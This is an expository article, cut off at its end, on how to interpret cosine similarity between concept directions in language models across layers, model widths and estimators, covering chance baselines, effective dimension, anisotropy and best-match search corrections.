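# Comparing agreement between concept directions across layers, model sizes and architectures

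## What does it mean for two concept directions to agree?

A concept direction is a vector that researchers take to represent a concept, such as honesty, refusal or positive sentiment, inside a neural network. Interpretability researchers mainly use these directions in language models to detect whether a concept is present in a text and to push a model's output toward or away from it. They often extract a direction in more than one way and report the cosine between the results as a measure of agreement. But a cosine of 0.3 can be strong evidence of a common direction in one layer of one model and no evidence at all in another layer or model.

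### Activations as vectors

Almost every current language model is a transformer, which keeps one vector for each token (a word or piece of a word). Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, present this vector as a residual stream that each layer reads from and adds to. The stream starts as the token's embedding, which is a learned vector. In each layer, an attention block gathers information from earlier tokens and adds its result to the stream. A feed-forward block then processes each token's vector separately and adds its result. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, define the vector after a given layer as the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all the blocks up to and including that layer.

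A model's width, written d, is the number of coordinates in its residual stream. It is the same at every layer of a model but varies between models. Gemma-3 4B, a small open model from Google, has a width of 2,560, and Qwen-3.5 9B, from Alibaba, has a width of 4,096.

The values in the stream for a particular input are its activations, so each token at each layer gives one point in a d-dimensional space. Much interpretability work assumes that a concept corresponds to a straight line through this space, so that one vector w is enough to describe it. In probing, researchers use the dot product w · h to score how much of the concept an activation h contains. In steering, they add a multiple of w to h during generation, which should make the concept more prominent in the output.

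### Four ways to estimate a direction

The simplest estimator is the difference of means. Take texts with the concept and texts without it, record the activations at one layer, average each group and subtract:

v = μ₁ − μ₀

Here μ₁ is the mean activation with the concept and μ₀ the mean without it.

A logistic probe is a linear classifier with weights w and an offset b, trained so that sigmoid(w · h + b) predicts the label as well as possible. The weight vector w is the probe direction. Many pipelines first standardise the activations, dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation, so the weights refer to the rescaled coordinates. To compare them with a difference of means, one has to divide each weight by the same standard deviation, as *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility* (2026) does.

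The probe direction and the difference of means can differ even with unlimited data. For the textbook case in which both groups are Gaussian with the same covariance Σ, Sadeghi and Becker give the probe direction as Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀). The probe therefore gives less weight to directions along which examples within a group vary a lot. For example, if the means differ by (1, 1) in two coordinates and the variances within each group are 1 and 9, the probe direction is (1, 1/9), and its cosine with the difference of means is 0.78. Both vectors are correct and free of noise, but they measure slightly different things. Real probes stray further from the formula. Sadeghi and Becker note that when there are fewer examples than coordinates and the groups are separable, a logistic probe with a vanishing penalty tends toward the direction that leaves the widest margin between the groups.

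The next estimator is the first principal component of paired differences, which is the direction along which the differences between paired activations vary most. In *AxBench*, a benchmark of steering and detection methods, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) pair the activations at random and scale every difference to length one before finding this direction. Unlike a difference of means, a principal component has no natural sign, since v and −v capture the same variance. *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (2026) therefore fixes the sign by a majority rule over labelled examples.

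The order within each contrast pair affects what centring removes. If every pair runs from "without" to "with", centring the differences before the analysis subtracts exactly the difference of means. This leaves only the contrasts' variation around their average, which may or may not point in the same direction as that average. If the order is random, the differences average close to zero, so centring removes little.

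A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that learns, without labels, to rebuild activations from a large dictionary of latents, only a few of which are active at a time. The researcher then picks the latent that seems to match the concept, for instance the one that best separates labelled examples. Each latent has an encoder vector, which determines when it is active, and a decoder vector, which it contributes to the reconstruction. Wu and colleagues use the encoder vector for detection and the decoder vector for steering. Anyone who reports a cosine with "the autoencoder direction" has to specify which vector they used.

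### The cosine

For two vectors u and v the cosine is the dot product divided by both lengths:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The vectors u = (3, 4) and v = (4, 3) have a dot product of 12 + 12 = 24, and each has length 5, so their cosine is 24/25 = 0.96. The cosine of u with (5, 0) is 0.6, and with (4, −3) it is 0. Making either vector ten times longer doesn't change the cosine. A cosine of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction, 0 means they are at right angles, and −1 means they point in opposite directions.

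Intermediate cosines are easy to overrate. A cosine of 0.3 corresponds to an angle of about 73 degrees, and only 9 per cent (0.3 squared) of one vector's squared length lies along the other. That would be poor agreement in two dimensions, but in several thousand, where two arbitrary vectors are almost always close to perpendicular, a cosine of 0.3 can be very unlikely to arise by chance.

### Three comparisons that look alike

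The agreement score here is the cosine between two directions for the same concept in the same layer of the same model. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, make this comparison in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They extract five directions each for deception, sycophancy and awareness of high stakes, using difference-of-means and logistic estimators and different ways of combining tokens, and compute all pairwise cosines at one layer per behaviour. They interpret values well below 1 as "genuinely different directions". That seems too quick, because two noisy estimates of a single direction can also have a cosine well below 1.

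One can instead keep the method fixed and compare directions from two layers of one model. The cosine can be computed because the layers have the same width, but it now measures how a direction changes with depth. In *Geometric Evolution Maps*, Henry (2026) computed differences of means for 17 concepts in 29 models. For each concept, he compared the directions at the start and end of a stretch of layers in which the concept becomes more separable. The mean absolute cosine was 0.285. Because he used only one method, this value is not evidence that methods disagree. Henry estimated the estimator's reproducibility at 0.970, so noise accounts for little of the change.

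The raw cosine between directions from two different models is undefined if the models have different widths, as with Gemma-3 4B (2,560 coordinates) and Qwen-3.5 9B (4,096). If the widths are equal, the cosine can be computed, but that doesn't make it meaningful. Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, point out that one can apply any invertible change of basis to a layer and undo it in the following blocks without changing the network's function. Each model's coordinates are in that sense arbitrary. For example, suppose we copy a two-coordinate model, rotate the copy's space by 90 degrees and adjust its later layers to match. The direction (3, 4) becomes (−4, 3) in the copy. The raw cosine between the two directions is 0, even though both models compute the same thing and represent the concept in the same way.

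Real models behave much like this example. In *Bilinear Coordinate Alignment for Training-Free Task-Vector Transfer*, Son, Jung and colleagues (2026) compared two vision transformers with the same architecture and width but different training data. The models arranged the same inputs in very similar patterns, yet the cosines between their raw activations were extremely low. Fitting the best rotation from one space to the other raised the cosines substantially. In language models, Murphy and Brostow found that a fitted rotation of word directions recovered 92 per cent of the steering effect of an unrestricted linear map.

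An agreement score avoids this problem because both directions are in the same space, so a rotation turns them together. Scores computed in two different models can therefore be compared. Stretching the space, however, can change the score. For example, multiplying the first coordinate by ten turns the perpendicular vectors (3, 4) and (4, −3) into (30, 4) and (40, −3), which have a cosine of 0.98. Two models can thus hold equivalent information and still give different agreement scores because one of them has a few coordinates on a much larger scale.

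### Cosines from a study of faithful reasoning

In *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Nguyen, Cox and colleagues (2026) report agreement scores that seem comparable between models. They studied chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model produces before its answer. They inserted a cue for a wrong option into multiple-choice questions, such as a sentence saying that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is C, and checked whether the model mentioned the cue in its reasoning. They wanted a vector that, when added to the residual stream, makes the model mention the cue more often.

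They built this vector in four ways. For the contrastive version, the models answered questions with the cue, and another language model sorted the responses by whether they acknowledged it. The vector is the mean activation over responses that acknowledged the cue minus the mean over those that didn't (171 and 112 responses, respectively, for Gemma-3 12B with the professor cue). The synthetic version is also a difference of means, but over template texts that either mention or ignore the cue, with roughly 260 to 290 of each. They optimised the other two vectors with up to 20 steps of gradient descent so that adding each one made certain target texts more likely. The specific version used targets that mention the particular cue, and the generic version used one fixed text about considering the hints in the problem.

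The cosines below are for the professor cue on GPQA, a set of hard science questions. Within each model, all four vectors come from the same layer.

| Pair of vectors | Gemma-3 4B, layer 3 | Qwen-3.5 9B, layer 9 | Gemma-3 12B, layer 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive and synthetic | 0.26 | −0.01 | 0.80 |
| Contrastive and optimised (specific) | −0.03 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Contrastive and optimised (generic) | −0.01 | −0.02 | −0.03 |
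| Synthetic and optimised (specific) | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| Synthetic and optimised (generic) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| The two optimised vectors | 0.39 | 0.23 | 0.43 |

The optimised vectors are almost perpendicular to both differences of means in every model, yet Nguyen and colleagues found that all four constructions had similar effects on behaviour. The best evidence for this similarity is from Gemma-3 12B on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, where each of the four raised the rate of acknowledgement by 24 to 28 percentage points. That setting differs from the one in the table and uses its own vectors at layer 10. On GPQA with the professor cue, the contrastive vector's effect in the same model was 6 points, plus or minus 9. In the smaller models most effects were near zero, and vectors with almost no effect will also look comparable.

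The top row is hard to explain. Both vectors are differences of means for the same concept in the same layer, so the choice of estimator cannot explain why they differ in the smaller models. Size alone is a poor explanation, since the 9B model scores below the 4B one, and three models from two families would not establish a trend anyway. We need to know four things about each number before we can tell whether the vectors really agree less in those models.

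The cosine between two concept directions can be compared with a chance baseline, the spread of cosines between directions that share no concept. Nguyen and colleagues estimate that this spread has a standard deviation of 0.016 to 0.020 for random directions in these models. By this standard, the cosine of 0.26 in Gemma-3 4B is far outside the range expected by chance, and only the Qwen value is consistent with no relation.

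The agreement between two concept directions is also limited by their reliability, measured as the cosine between two estimates of the same direction from separate data. In one model, on English text, *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility* reports a cosine of 0.858 for differences of means and 0.516 for probe weights. If the contrastive vector in Qwen changes greatly when re-estimated on fresh responses, it could not have matched the synthetic vector closely, whatever the model represents.

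A layer's geometry can make the chance baseline misleading. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) reports a cosine of about 0.75 between two random activations in middle layers, while random directions stay within ±0.03. A difference of means cancels what all activations share but not uneven variance, which can still raise the cosine between unrelated directions.

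The choice of layer may matter most in this case. Nguyen and colleagues trained a linear probe for acknowledgement at every layer and kept the layer with the best score on held-out data. All the probes fitted their training data perfectly, because there were more coordinates than examples. On held-out data, the selected probes ranked an acknowledging response above a non-acknowledging one only 61 to 65 per cent of the time, where chance is 50. They call the criterion weak, and it selected layer 3 for the comparison in one model and layer 15 in another.

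The results are different at middle layers. Nguyen and colleagues rebuilt the synthetic vectors for all four of their cues and found an average cosine between cues of 0.88 at layer 17 of Gemma-3 4B, 0.71 at layer 16 of Qwen-3.5 9B and 0.88 at layer 24 of Gemma-3 12B. The average is as high in the smallest model as in the largest, which makes it hard to attribute the 0.26 to model size. However, these values compare cues within one construction, so they cannot replace the top row of the table, and the templates could account for some of the alignment. The cosine between contrastive and synthetic vectors at these layers would be more informative, but Nguyen and colleagues give middle-layer results only for synthetic vectors.

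## How large a cosine does chance produce in models of different width?

Two unrelated directions almost never have a cosine of exactly zero. Its typical distance from zero depends on how many dimensions such directions spread over, which can be far fewer than the model's width.

### When every orientation is equally likely

Take two unit vectors u and v in a d-dimensional space, pointing in independent directions, with every direction equally likely. Their cosine is u₁v₁ + … + u_dv_d. The mean is 0, because −u is as likely as u. For the variance, note that the squared coordinates of u add up to 1 and all have the same average, so each averages 1/d. The same holds for v, so each product has an average square of 1/d². Products for different coordinates are uncorrelated, and there are d of them:

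variance of cos(u, v) = d × 1/d² = 1/d

The standard deviation is therefore 1/√d.

*Vision Hopfield Memory Networks for Image Recognition* (2026) derives the same variance from a weaker assumption, that reordering the coordinates or flipping their signs leaves the distribution unchanged. This assumption doesn't determine the shape of the cosine's distribution. For example, if both vectors are randomly chosen coordinate axes, the cosine is ±1 with probability 1/d and 0 otherwise, so its variance is still 1/d but its distribution isn't bell-shaped.

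With every direction equally likely, the shape is known exactly. Smith, Ortmann and colleagues (2023), in *On the distribution of cosine similarity with application to biology*, rotate the space until v lies along the first axis. The cosine is then just the first coordinate of u. One can generate u by taking d independent standard normal numbers and dividing by the length of the resulting vector, so the squared cosine is Z₁² / (Z₁² + … + Z_d²), a ratio with a known distribution. It follows that

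(1 + cos)/2 ~ Beta((d − 1)/2, (d − 1)/2)

or, equivalently, that the density at cosine c is proportional to (1 − c²)^((d − 3)/2). The normal approximation is good very early: Cai, Fan and Jiang (2013), in *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres*, find that the suitably scaled angle is already close to normal in five dimensions.

The next table applies this to three widths. The last column comes from the Beta distribution.

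| Width d | Standard deviation 1/√d | Three standard deviations | 0.3 in standard deviations | Probability of a cosine beyond ±0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,152 | 0.029 | 0.088 | 10 | about 10⁻²⁵ |
| 4,096 | 0.016 | 0.047 | 19 | about 10⁻⁸⁵ |
| 8,192 | 0.011 | 0.033 | 27 | about 10⁻¹⁶⁹ |

Work on language models usually compares cosines with a standard deviation of 1/√d. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) derives this value for vectors with independent normal coordinates, and *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) treats three standard deviations as the threshold for significance. Nguyen and colleagues also give 1/√d as the chance range, for widths of 4,096 and 2,560. By this measure, their cosine of 0.26 in Gemma-3 4B is 13 standard deviations from zero.

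### When directions favour part of the space

The assumption of even spread is wrong for transformers. In *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers*, Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024) found clearly positive average cosines between activations in at least some layers of almost every transformer they tested. Only uneven variance affects a difference of means, because the subtraction cancels any offset the activations share.

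Suppose we split a set of texts at random into two groups of n and subtract one group's mean activation from the other's. No concept separates the groups, so the difference is only noise. If the activations have covariance Σ, the difference has covariance 2Σ/n and, with enough texts, is close to Gaussian even if single activations are not. The factor 2/n changes only the length of the difference, so it doesn't affect the cosine. We can therefore model the cosine between two independent noise directions as the cosine between two independent Gaussian vectors x and y, each with covariance Σ.

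Ma and Li (2026), in *Trainability Beyond Linearity in Variational Quantum Objectives*, answer it in an appendix to a paper on quantum computing, and Smith and colleagues reach the same formula. Choose axes along the eigenvectors of Σ, so that the coordinates are uncorrelated and have variances λ₁, …, λ_d. Each product xᵢyᵢ then has mean 0 and average square λᵢ², which means that the average of (x · y)² is the sum of the λᵢ², or tr(Σ²). The squared length of each vector averages the sum of the λᵢ, or tr Σ. If the lengths don't vary much, we can replace them by their averages:

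average of cos² ≈ tr(Σ²) / (tr Σ)² = 1 / d_eff

Here d_eff = (tr Σ)² / tr(Σ²) is the effective dimension, also called the participation ratio. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) notes that it equals d when all the variances are equal and 1 when all the variance lies along a single direction. That paper subtracts the mean before computing d_eff, so the result measures how the variance is distributed across directions and is not affected by any shared offset.

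The chance spread is now about 1/√d_eff, and the width has dropped out of the formula.

| Effective dimension | Standard deviation | 0.3 in standard deviations | Probability of a cosine beyond ±0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.316 | 0.9 | 37 per cent |
| 50 | 0.141 | 2.1 | 3 per cent |
| 500 | 0.045 | 6.7 | about 10⁻¹¹ |

The probabilities apply when variance is spread equally over the given number of directions. A cosine of 0.3 could easily arise by chance in the first row, is borderline in the second and is extremely unlikely to arise by chance in the third. All three rows could describe layers of models with a width of 4,096.

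A single high-variance direction can greatly reduce the effective dimension. Suppose that in a space of 4,096 dimensions one direction has 1,000 times the variance of each of the others. It carries only about a fifth of the total variance, but the effective dimension falls from 4,096 to 26. In general, a direction that carries a share p of the variance caps the effective dimension at 1/p², however wide the model is. Small values do occur in practice. Across 18 models, *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (Guda, 2026) found fewer than 20 effective dimensions in the part of the residual stream closest to the next-token prediction on simple prompts, almost regardless of width.

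Smith and colleagues also show that, for two centred vectors from the same distribution, the variance of the cosine is smallest when all the eigenvalues are equal. In that setting, 1/√d is therefore the smallest spread that chance can produce, and using it as the baseline overstates the evidence for agreement when the eigenvalues are unequal.

#### Where the formula fails

The weak step in the formula is replacing the vectors' lengths with their averages. For Gaussian vectors, the squared length has a relative standard deviation of √(2/d_eff), which is 6 per cent at an effective dimension of 500 but 45 per cent at 10. When one direction dominates, unusually long vectors are long because of that direction, and their dot products contribute most to tr(Σ²). Dividing by their true lengths would shrink these products, but the formula divides by the average length, so it overstates the chance spread.

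For instance, if two coordinates have variances 9 and 1, the effective dimension is 1.22 and the formula gives an average squared cosine of 0.82, but the exact value is 0.625. The error is smaller in the example where one direction has 1,000 times the variance. There the formula gives a spread of 0.20, and the true value is about 0.16. A low effective dimension alone does not make the formula inaccurate. If the variance is spread equally over r directions and is zero elsewhere, the average squared cosine is exactly 1/r, as the formula predicts, even for r = 2.

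A dominant direction also changes the shape of the distribution, because the cosine is then mostly the product of two Gaussian numbers. Such a product is more often near zero, and more often extreme, than a Gaussian variable with the same variance, so the probability of falling more than two standard deviations from the mean is no longer 5 per cent.

Smith and colleagues tested the formula on simulated vectors with 100 to 1,000 dimensions and unequal eigenvalues, and the predicted and observed variances had a correlation of 0.9995. But they drew the eigenvalues from gamma distributions with settings that typically give an effective dimension about a quarter of the full one. This is a milder test than a spectrum in which one eigenvalue is far larger than thousands of others would be.

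#### Which covariance to use

The Σ in the formula describes how unrelated *directions* vary. For differences between random groups of texts, Σ is the activation covariance, up to scale. Directions for real but unrelated concepts may vary differently, so it is safer to compute cosines between such directions than to assume the activation covariance applies to them.

The two directions may also come from distributions with different covariances, Σᵤ and Σᵥ. Ma and Li give a version for this case:

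average of cos² ≈ tr(ΣᵤΣᵥ) / (tr Σᵤ · tr Σᵥ)

If one of the directions is equally likely to point anywhere, the right-hand side is 1/d whatever the other covariance is. Researchers often compare a concept direction with vectors from a random number generator as a control. Those vectors have no preferred orientation, so their cosines with the concept direction will have a spread of 1/√d in every layer, including layers where two unrelated concepts routinely reach a cosine of 0.3. Because this spread depends only on d, the control cannot detect uneven variance.

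The formula also implies that chance level depends on which methods one compares. Suppose differences of means for unrelated concepts have covariance Σ. The textbook probe direction multiplies a difference of means by Σ⁻¹, so probe directions have covariance Σ⁻¹. The average squared cosine between a difference of means for one concept and a probe for another is about d / (tr Σ · tr Σ⁻¹), which is never more than 1/d. If Σ has variance 1 in half the directions and 100 in the other half, the spread of these cosines is about five times narrower than 1/√d. The exact factor applies only to textbook probes, but even within one layer, a cosine of 0.1 between two differences of means and a cosine of 0.1 between a difference of means and a probe may differ greatly in how likely they are to arise by chance.

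The chance distribution need not be centred on zero, as it has been so far. When directions share a common component μ, the average cosine is about ‖μ‖² / (‖μ‖² + tr Σ), according to Smith and colleagues. A shared comparison group can easily create such a component. For example, a researcher might subtract the mean of the same neutral texts from the mean for each of two concepts. If all three means vary independently and by the same amount, the neutral mean supplies half of the expected squared length of each direction, and the two directions have an average cosine of 0.5 even though the concepts have nothing in common.

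The cosine of 0.26 from Gemma-3 4B is at least three standard deviations from zero only if the effective dimension is at least (3/0.26)², or about 133, out of a width of 2,560. The threshold is 100 for a cosine of 0.3 and 14 for the 0.80 in Gemma-3 12B. The 0.80 is therefore hard to attribute to uneven variance. The 0.26 might be due to it, but checking would require measuring the spread of unrelated directions in layer 3.

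### The best match among many candidates

Researchers often search an autoencoder's dictionary for the latent that best matches a concept direction. *A is for Absorption* (2024), for example, trains a logistic probe for each possible first letter of a token, then picks the latent whose encoder vector has the highest cosine with the probe. The best match in such a search will have a sizeable cosine even if no latent is related to the concept.

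The size follows from the tail of the normal distribution. The probability that a chance cosine exceeds t standard deviations falls roughly as exp(−t²/2). Among m candidates we expect about one to exceed the point where this probability is 1/m, which is t = √(2 ln m). The largest chance cosine is therefore about

√(2 ln m / d)

With 65,536 latents at a width of 2,304, this is 0.10, nearly five times the standard deviation of 0.021 for a single comparison. (It is slightly too high, as the approximation ignores slower terms. The average maximum is closer to 0.09.)

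The chance maximum depends on the number of candidates only through that number's logarithm, so doubling the dictionary raises the maximum by 3 per cent. Near-duplicate latents barely matter for the same reason. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) reports such latents in autoencoders for layer 12 of gemma-2-2b, which has this width. Cosines between nearest neighbours there are well above those of random vectors, and some dictionaries have 10 to 100 latents with a neighbour at a cosine above 0.97.

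Effective dimension (d_eff) has a much larger influence. If the latents and the concept direction lie mostly in the same part of the space, d_eff replaces d. At an effective dimension of 500, the best of 65,536 unrelated latents reaches a cosine of about 0.2. Below roughly 200, it reaches 0.3, so a match that looks impressive could come entirely from picking the best of many latents.

Re-estimating the concept direction on new texts removes only the part of the match that came from noise in the first estimate. Even a perfectly measured direction would lie closer to some of 65,536 unrelated vectors than to others. The highest cosine from the search therefore has to be compared with the highest cosines from other searches, for instance the same search run with directions for unrelated concepts.

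Cai and colleagues discuss the same problem in ordinary statistics, where a researcher with many variables will always find some that correlate with the outcome. In that setting, a correlation counts as spurious if it falls below a high quantile of the distribution of the maximum correlation produced by chance. They also derive the largest cosine among all pairs of n random vectors, which is about √(4 ln n / d). The factor is 4 instead of 2 because the number of pairs grows as n². For the dictionary above this gives 0.14, the relevant chance level for a search for the two most similar latents.

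Measures other than the cosine can give better evidence of a match. *A is for Absorption* reports that one latent stands out clearly for most letters. A sparse probe that selects a single latent by how well it predicts the letter gives nearly identical results. Two selection rules are unlikely to select the same unrelated latent out of 16,000.

Comparing subspaces also involves a search. Park, Pyun and Jo (2026), in *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, trained one linear probe for the correct answer to a question and another for the answer the model would choose. Each probe has one weight vector per answer option, and these vectors span a small subspace. To compare two subspaces, one finds the closest pair of directions, one from each subspace, then the closest pair at right angles to the first, and so on. The angles between the paired directions are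 called principal angles. For two random k-dimensional subspaces, the root-mean-square cosine of these angles is √(k/d). This is larger than the 1/√d for single directions because the search has more directions to choose from.

Park and colleagues compared their probes with random subspaces of matching size, which had a mean principal angle of about 88.7 degrees, equivalent to a cosine of 0.023. The angles between the probes' subspaces were 60 to 80 degrees in middle layers and approached 90 degrees in later ones. The baseline correctly accounts for the search for the best-aligned directions in two subspaces, but it assumes that directions are spread evenly, so the middle-layer result may look more surprising than it is.

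Picking the best of several layers or pairs of methods after seeing the cosines requires the same correction. By the same formula, the best of 100 independent comparisons lies about three standard deviations from the mean (a more exact calculation gives two and a half). Neighbouring layers are far from independent, so the true figure will be lower.

### Significance and strength

Dividing each cosine by its chance standard deviation adjusts for the large differences in chance level between models. With even spread, this means multiplying the cosine by √d. The product measures how surprising the cosine would be if the directions were unrelated, not how closely they align.

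An angle of 73 degrees between two directions gives a score of 10 in a model of width 1,152 and 27 in a model of width 8,192. Ranking by this score would therefore put the wider model far ahead, even though the directions agree equally well in both. Conversely, a score of 10 corresponds to a cosine of 0.29 in the narrower model, where one vector has about 9 per cent of its squared length along the other, and to a cosine of 0.11 in the wider model, where the share is about 1 per cent.

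The same distinction applies to correlations, because Pearson's correlation is the cosine between two lists of numbers after subtracting each list's mean, as Smith and colleagues point out. A model's width corresponds to the sample size. A correlation of 0.3 over 8,000 people is more certain to be real than the same correlation over 1,000, but the relationship isn't any stronger.

If a model stores every coordinate of its residual stream twice, and its later layers are adjusted so that the output stays the same, no cosine changes, because the dot product and both squared lengths double. But d also doubles, so multiplying by √d raises every score by 41 per cent. The effective dimension, d_eff, which measures how widely the variance is spread, does not change. Multiplying by √d_eff instead removes this artefact, but the score still measures how surprising the cosine would be by chance. Smith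 and colleagues make a related point about data analysis, that extra features containing only noise narrow the chance distribution without making related items easier to recognise.

Henry met this issue when testing whether concept directions matter more than random ones. He removed the component along a direction from the activations and measured how much less the two groups of texts separated. Removing the concept direction cut the separation by 66.3 per cent on average, against 0.07 per cent for random directions, a ratio of more than 900. The concept direction also had a larger effect than all ten random ones in each of 472 comparisons. But removing a random direction also removes a share of the concept direction equal to their squared cosine, which averages 1/d. The same 66.3 per cent effect would therefore give a ratio of about 760 at a width of 1,152 and 5,400 at 8,192. For this reason,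 Henry reports the ratio as a description and does not call it an effect size. Unlike the ratio, the 66.3 per cent reduction can be compared between models of different width.

A cosine can also be far larger than chance would produce and still be too small for the purpose at hand. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) compares two dictionaries for GPT-2 small, with 768 and 1,536 latents. The larger one has a latent for the phrase "make sure", and its nearest latents in the smaller dictionary have a cosine of around 0.3. GPT-2 small has a width of 768, so if directions are spread evenly, a cosine of 0.3 is 8 standard deviations from zero. It is also more than twice the 0.13 expected from the best of 768 unrelated latents. The paper still treats "make sure" as having no counterpart in the smaller dictionary, which is reasonable because over 90 per cent of the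 vector's squared length lies outside the direction of its closest match.

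## How does anisotropy change agreement from layer to layer?

Researchers call a layer anisotropic when its activations are spread unevenly across directions. The activations may share a large mean, which places them all far from the origin in the same direction, or most of their variance around that mean may lie in a few directions. Uneven variance can change almost any cosine between concept directions. The most common measure of anisotropy instead detects a shared mean, which usually cannot change these cosines.

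### A shared mean and uneven variance

Suppose the mean activation in a layer is (10, 0), and two activations are (10, 1) and (10, −1). Their cosine is 0.98, even though they deviate from the mean in opposite directions. A difference of means is unaffected, because subtraction cancels the shared (10, 0).

Subtraction does not fully cancel the shared mean if the two groups' activations differ in average length. Suppose the shared mean has a length of 100 and activations with the concept are 2 per cent longer than those without it. The subtraction then leaves a component of length 2 along the shared mean. If the concept's own shift also has a length of 2 and is at right angles to the shared mean, this component is half of the squared length of the difference. Two unrelated concepts that both meet these conditions would have directions with a cosine of 0.5. Researchers can check for this problem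 by comparing the average lengths of the activations in the two groups.

Uneven variance still affects a concept direction computed by subtracting one group mean from another, because the sampling noise in that difference is largest where the activations vary most. Probes and principal components depend on the variance even without sampling noise.

Anisotropy is usually measured by the average cosine between randomly chosen activations. For independent draws, this equals the squared length of the vector obtained by scaling every activation to length one and then averaging. If the activations lie symmetrically around the origin, that vector is zero, so a layer could have nearly all its variance in one direction and still have an average cosine of 0.

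### From average cosines to dominant coordinates

*How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019) measured the average cosine between random words in each layer of three early language models. In GPT-2, it was about 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 and then rose to almost 1 in the last layer. The meaning of a given cosine depends on this average. If two occurrences of the same word have a cosine of 0.95, the model represents them almost identically when random words average 0, but they are less alike than random words when the average is 0.99. Ethayarajh therefore computed a separate baseline for each layer and subtracted it. Concept directions also need a baseline for each layer, but a different one, because taking a difference of means already removes the mean that the representations share.

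Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, showed that a few coordinates produce most of the anisotropy. A cosine is a sum of one term per coordinate, so they could calculate how much each coordinate contributes to the average cosine. In GPT-2's last layer, three of the 768 coordinates contributed 97 per cent of it. In two late layers of another model, XLNet, a single coordinate contributed more than 99 per cent. That coordinate had a mean of 180 in XLNet's final layer, while the others averaged about −0.08 with a standard deviation of 0.77.

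Timkey and van Schijndel also distinguished coordinates with a large mean from those with a large variance. A large but constant coordinate raises every cosine by a similar amount, so it hardly affects which pairs look most alike. A coordinate with a mean of zero and a huge variance largely determines which pairs look alike, even though it leaves the average cosine near zero. To find coordinates with this second effect, they removed the top contributors and correlated the new cosines with the old ones. In layer 11 of BERT, the new cosines explained less than 5 per cent of the variance in the originals after removing one coordinate. In layer 11 of GPT-2, they explained 97 per cent after removing one coordinate and 35 per cent after removing three. Removing coordinates from the input embeddings changed little in most of the models, so the dominance of a few coordinates developed with depth.

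Rare words can push a model's activations in a common direction during training, but anisotropy also appears in models without word vocabularies. Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2023), in *Is Anisotropy Inherent to Transformers?*, found high average cosines in models that read characters, and averages of at least 0.2 in every layer of every speech model they tested. Results for vision transformers were more mixed, and one had averages near zero in every layer.

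They also tested whether a shared mean explains the high cosines by correlating the length of the mean activation with the average cosine across layers. They found no significant correlation in several models. This is weak evidence against a shared mean, because the average cosine depends on how long the mean is relative to the activations. If every activation doubles in length between two layers, the mean also doubles in length and the average cosine stays the same.

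### How the two kinds change with depth

In more recent models, the shared mean and the uneven variance can change differently across layers. Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, ran 10,000 Wikipedia passages through three models of similar size and recorded the final token's activation at each layer. The average cosine hardly changed across all layers but the last, staying at about 0.2 in Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B and about 0.8 in Pythia-6.9B.

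They also computed an entropy of the eigenvalues, which is high when the variance is spread over many directions. This entropy rose strongly in the early layers and fell in the later ones. A baseline built from average cosines would be nearly flat across these layers and would miss this change in how the variance is spread, which is what matters for concept directions. The results also depend on which tokens are compared. Schulte and Rügamer note that another group found cosines rising with depth in Llama when it compared tokens from the same prompt instead of different prompts.

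In *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, Oskin (2026) measured the effective dimension, d_eff, directly in 12-layer models the size of the smallest GPT-2. It fell to roughly 10 in the middle layers and rose to 70 or more in the last layer. If unrelated concept directions vary as the activations do, the cosine between them has a standard deviation of 1/√d_eff, which is about 0.32 in the middle layers and 0.12 in the last. A cosine of 0.3 would then be less than one standard deviation from zero in a middle layer, but two and a half in the last layer of the same model.

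Schulte and Rügamer found a different profile, in which variance became more concentrated again in later layers. The models, the tokens and the treatment of the last layer all differ, so neither result can replace measuring the layer in question.

A model's performance doesn't determine its effective dimension either. Oskin trained some models with an extra penalty that pushed every layer toward the directions used for output. The effective dimension of their working layers fell from about 25 to 14, but their scores on text prediction and two language benchmarks stayed within the normal range. Inserting a fixed rotation midway through the network instead gave about twice the normal effective dimension, again at normal quality. The chance spread is 0.27 with the penalty and 0.14 with the rotation, so two models with the same width and similar benchmark scores could differ by a factor of two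 in the cosines they produce by chance.

### Why a probe turns away from the difference of means

Uneven variance also affects directions for the same concept. If two Gaussian groups have the same covariance Σ and their means differ by δ, the ideal probe direction is w = Σ⁻¹δ.

To find the cosine between the two, choose axes along the eigenvectors of Σ, with variances λ₁, …, λ_d. Let aᵢ be the share of δ's squared length that lies along axis i, so the shares add up to 1. The probe divides each component of δ by λᵢ, which gives

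cos(δ, w) = (Σᵢ aᵢ/λᵢ) / √(Σᵢ aᵢ/λᵢ²)

The numerator is a weighted average of 1/λ, and the denominator is the root mean square of the same quantity. The cosine is therefore below 1 unless the variance is the same in every direction where δ has a nonzero component.

In the earlier example with variances of 1 and 9, δ = (1, 1) and w = (1, 1/9) had a cosine of 0.78. The probe gives more weight to the coordinate with less variance, where the same shift separates the groups more cleanly.

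The cosine can fall much further. Let k be the ratio of the largest variance to the smallest. The lowest possible cosine is

2√k / (1 + k)

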